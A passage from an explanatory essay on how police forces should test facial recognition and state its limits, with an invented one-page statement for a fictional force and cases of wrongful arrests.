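independent ones. With 300 people, five pictures each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,500 searches are worth about 500.

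A police force should start with its own casework when listing the untested conditions. It could take a month's probe images, sort them by source and quality, and mark which kinds appeared in the test. This would show how much of the casework the test covers, which the vendor can't know. The statement should give the share of searched people missing from the gallery as a range, because the force can estimate it only from solved cases.

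Detroit's current rules are a good model for stating which actions are permitted. They don't allow an arrest based only on a face search and a line-up. According to the ACLU of Maryland, a supervisor must also confirm before any line-up that there is reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the search. This stops police from showing a witness a lookalike whom only the algorithm has picked out.

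The agency should test again after a new software version, a different threshold, new cameras or a much larger gallery. It also needs to count its mistakes between tests, or it won't notice gradual changes. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and regulators found that it hadn't tested accuracy in use, enforced standards for image quality or tracked false alerts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff followed, confronted and searched customers because of these alerts, and regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

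### An example on one page

Westmarch Police, an invented force, uses facial recognition software to compare stills from street and shop cameras with 500,000 custody photographs. The vendor tested the software only on sharp portraits. All the figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Westmarch Police, camera-still searches, product version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Web photographs from 2014 to 2021; the vendor doesn't name the websites |
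| Overlap with test identities | Unknown; the vendor hasn't checked |
| Test images | Sharp, front-facing portraits of 2,000 adults aged 18 to 60, with at least 120 pixels between the eyes; no results by ethnic group |
| Amount of evidence | 2,000 mated and 2,000 non-mated searches, one of each per person |
| Gallery | 100,000 portraits in the test; 500,000 custody photographs in use |
| Results at a threshold of 0.62, on portraits | Found 98.0% of enrolled people (97.3% to 98.6%); returned someone in 0.5% of non-mated searches (0.2% to 0.9%), or about 2.5% if scaled to our gallery |
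| Never tested | Camera stills, which are all of our probes; blur, low resolution, high camera angles, darkness, hats and masks; anyone under 18 or over 60 |
| Score | A measure of similarity from −1 to 1, not the probability of a match |
| People not in the gallery | 60% of offenders in 200 solved cases (53% to 67%); probably more in unsolved cases |
| Permitted action | Look for other evidence. No stop, arrest, warrant application or line-up on the basis of a result |
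| Test again | Before using results from stills in any investigation; then after any change of software, threshold or cameras, when the gallery passes 625,000, or after 12 months |

The 2.5% comes from the gallery formula, which assumes that comparisons are independent. The limit of 625,000 is a judgement. A gallery of that size would raise the calculated rate to about 3.1%, a change smaller than the uncertainty in the test.

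The page gives no probability that a match is correct, because the force can't calculate one. If stills worked as well as portraits and 40% of the people sought were in the gallery, about 96% of results would include the right person. If the system found only 60% of enrolled people and the false match rate rose tenfold, that share would fall to about 64%. Blur might instead make false matches rarer but leave the system finding almost nobody. The force can't tell from the test on portraits which case is closest to the truth.

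A chief constable who read this page should conclude that the product isn't ready for suspect searches with stills. The force may not welcome that conclusion after buying the product, so it has good reason to ask for the vendor's part of the statement before signing the contract.

### What the operator should see

If Westmarch ran a pilot before completing its own test, the screen could show this sentence beside each candidate:

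> This person may be a lookalike. Nobody has tested this software on camera stills, and the person you want may not be in the database. You need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance before any arrest or line-up.

"93% match" is shorter and easier to remember than a statement of dataset limits, but readers can't tell from this precise number what it measures, how often strangers score as high, whether the probe was good enough, or what an officer may do next.

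SAFR's *How do I interpret the % match* shows how far a vendor's match percentage can be from its everyday meaning. It describes a score between 93% and 100% as a close match, "but not certain enough to unlock the door". A score from 86% to 93% is a possible match with low confidence, and one from 82% to 86% is a similar face "with no confidence of match". An officer using SAFR would therefore be wrong to read 85% as a strong match. Scores can also exceed 100%, so they aren't probabilities. These ranges apply only to SAFR's software and can't explain the scores that Florida police reported for Dillon and Richardson.

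Another SAFR help page may mislead readers by using the term "match probability" for a feature that labels someone a "Close Match" if the difference between the images falls between two settings. The customer chooses those settings, so the label doesn't measure how often such matches are right.

Police documents usually call a result an investigative lead. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* uses that phrase and treats probe images of unknown suspects as tips. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, as quoted by the ACLU of Minnesota, calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Even "strong" may be an overstatement, because in the earlier calculation for a loose threshold, only a quarter of results included the right person when one in ten of the people sought was in the gallery.

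Once a force has tested its own stills, it can replace the warning with numbers. Suppose Westmarch finds that the system returns 70% of enrolled people and returns someone in 12% of non-mated searches. If 40% of the people sought are in the gallery, the screen could show: "Of every 100 searches like this one, about 35 return someone, and about 7 of those 35 return only the wrong person." The force would have to change the numbers for a type of crime in which fewer offenders are enrolled. It should also give separate numbers for much better or worse images, if it has tested enough of them.

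Leaving the similarity score off the screen probably does little harm. In the experiments in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people were equally accurate whether they saw the system's score or only its decision. If reviewers see the score after deciding, Stewart and Kukucka suggest recording any change they then make to their decision. They also recommend reminding reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list, a precaution borrowed from research on eyewitness line-ups. Nobody has yet compared sentences like the ones above with "93% match" in an experiment on reviewers, so the wording is reasonable but unproven.

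### Can a police force get the data?

Local tests need images of people whose identity is certain, and these are scarce. Governments hold huge labelled collections of passport photographs, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that no comparable collection exists for difficult conditions. IJB-S, a research benchmark of surveillance video, begins to fill this gap.

A force can still collect a useful sample. Westmarch could ask 300 volunteers with no custody photograph to walk past its cameras. It could search for them in its ordinary gallery to measure false positives, then add a custody-style portrait of each to a test copy of the gallery and search again to measure misses. The volunteers might be older or less ethnically diverse than the people police look for, and portraits taken the same month wouldn't test ageing. The force could therefore add real probe images from closed cases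 in which fingerprints or DNA confirmed who was pictured, though solved cases may have better images than unsolved ones.

Synthetic faces could help Westmarch choose a starting threshold, with the safety margin Apila recommends for very low false match rates, but not supply its error rates. *Saving Face* (2020) describes ethical tensions in how auditors build and use facial recognition benchmarks, and a police test set of real faces would need clear rules on consent and deletion.

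Westmarch can test for rare false matches with a few hundred non-mated searches, because each search makes 500,000 comparisons. A false positive rate of 2.5% per search in a gallery of that size corresponds to a false match rate of about one in 20 million comparisons, but the force doesn't have to measure that rate separately because it mainly needs to know how often a whole search goes wrong. If 36 of 300 non-mated searches returned someone, the false positive rate would be 12%, with a range of about 9% to 16%, which is precise enough to show that the result from portraits doesn't apply.

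If none of $n$ independent searches returned anyone, the false positive rate would probably be below $3/n$. With 300 people, that is 1%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the force would need about 3,000 people and no false positives. Comparing groups is even harder. With six groups of 50, finding no false positives would only show that each group's rate was probably below about 6%. Forces with the same software and similar cameras could pool their tests, but a single small force can't rule out serious differences between groups, and it should say so in its statement.

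### Will anyone read it, and will it change anything?

People often don't read long documents, so the amount of detail should depend on the reader. An operator needs the sentence on the screen, a supervisor or judge needs the page, and auditors and defence lawyers need the full test results, along with the probe and candidate list from the case. In the declaration published by NACDL, Garvie points out that the list may show that the algorithm ranked someone else above the defendant in similarity to the person in the probe.

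Short warnings can fail too. The ACLU of Maryland found that police had received one in most of the known wrongful arrests. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, the warning included "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". Detroit had a similar rule from 2019, but in 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had followed up the match only with a photo line-up. The ACLU argues that the surveillance footage and witness interviews would easily have shown that the culprit wasn't visibly pregnant.

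These cases don't show how often warnings fail, because nobody counts the arrests that a warning prevented. But they suggest that telling officers to investigate further is too vague, since a detective can believe a line-up is enough. Software and paperwork can enforce some of the limits instead. The software could reject probe images below a tested quality and stop operators from lowering the threshold. A warrant form could require the detective to name evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, and require a supervisor's signature.

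The statement could also protect the wrong people. A vendor that writes "not tested on camera stills" may still sell the product to police and blame them for errors. A force could publish the statement, carry on as before and call itself transparent. To prevent this, an untested condition needs a consequence, such as a ban on searches with that kind of image outside a test. Cuellar and colleagues report that courts are beginning to require disclosure of facial recognition searches. In keeping with that change, the force should attach the statement to warrant applications and give it to the defence. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests excluding evidence when police break the required procedures, which would give prosecutors a reason to check that police followed them.

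A careful statement could make a surveillance programme look more acceptable than it is, even if it follows these rules. If a city council opposes face searches on principle, good documentation is no reason for it to change its mind.
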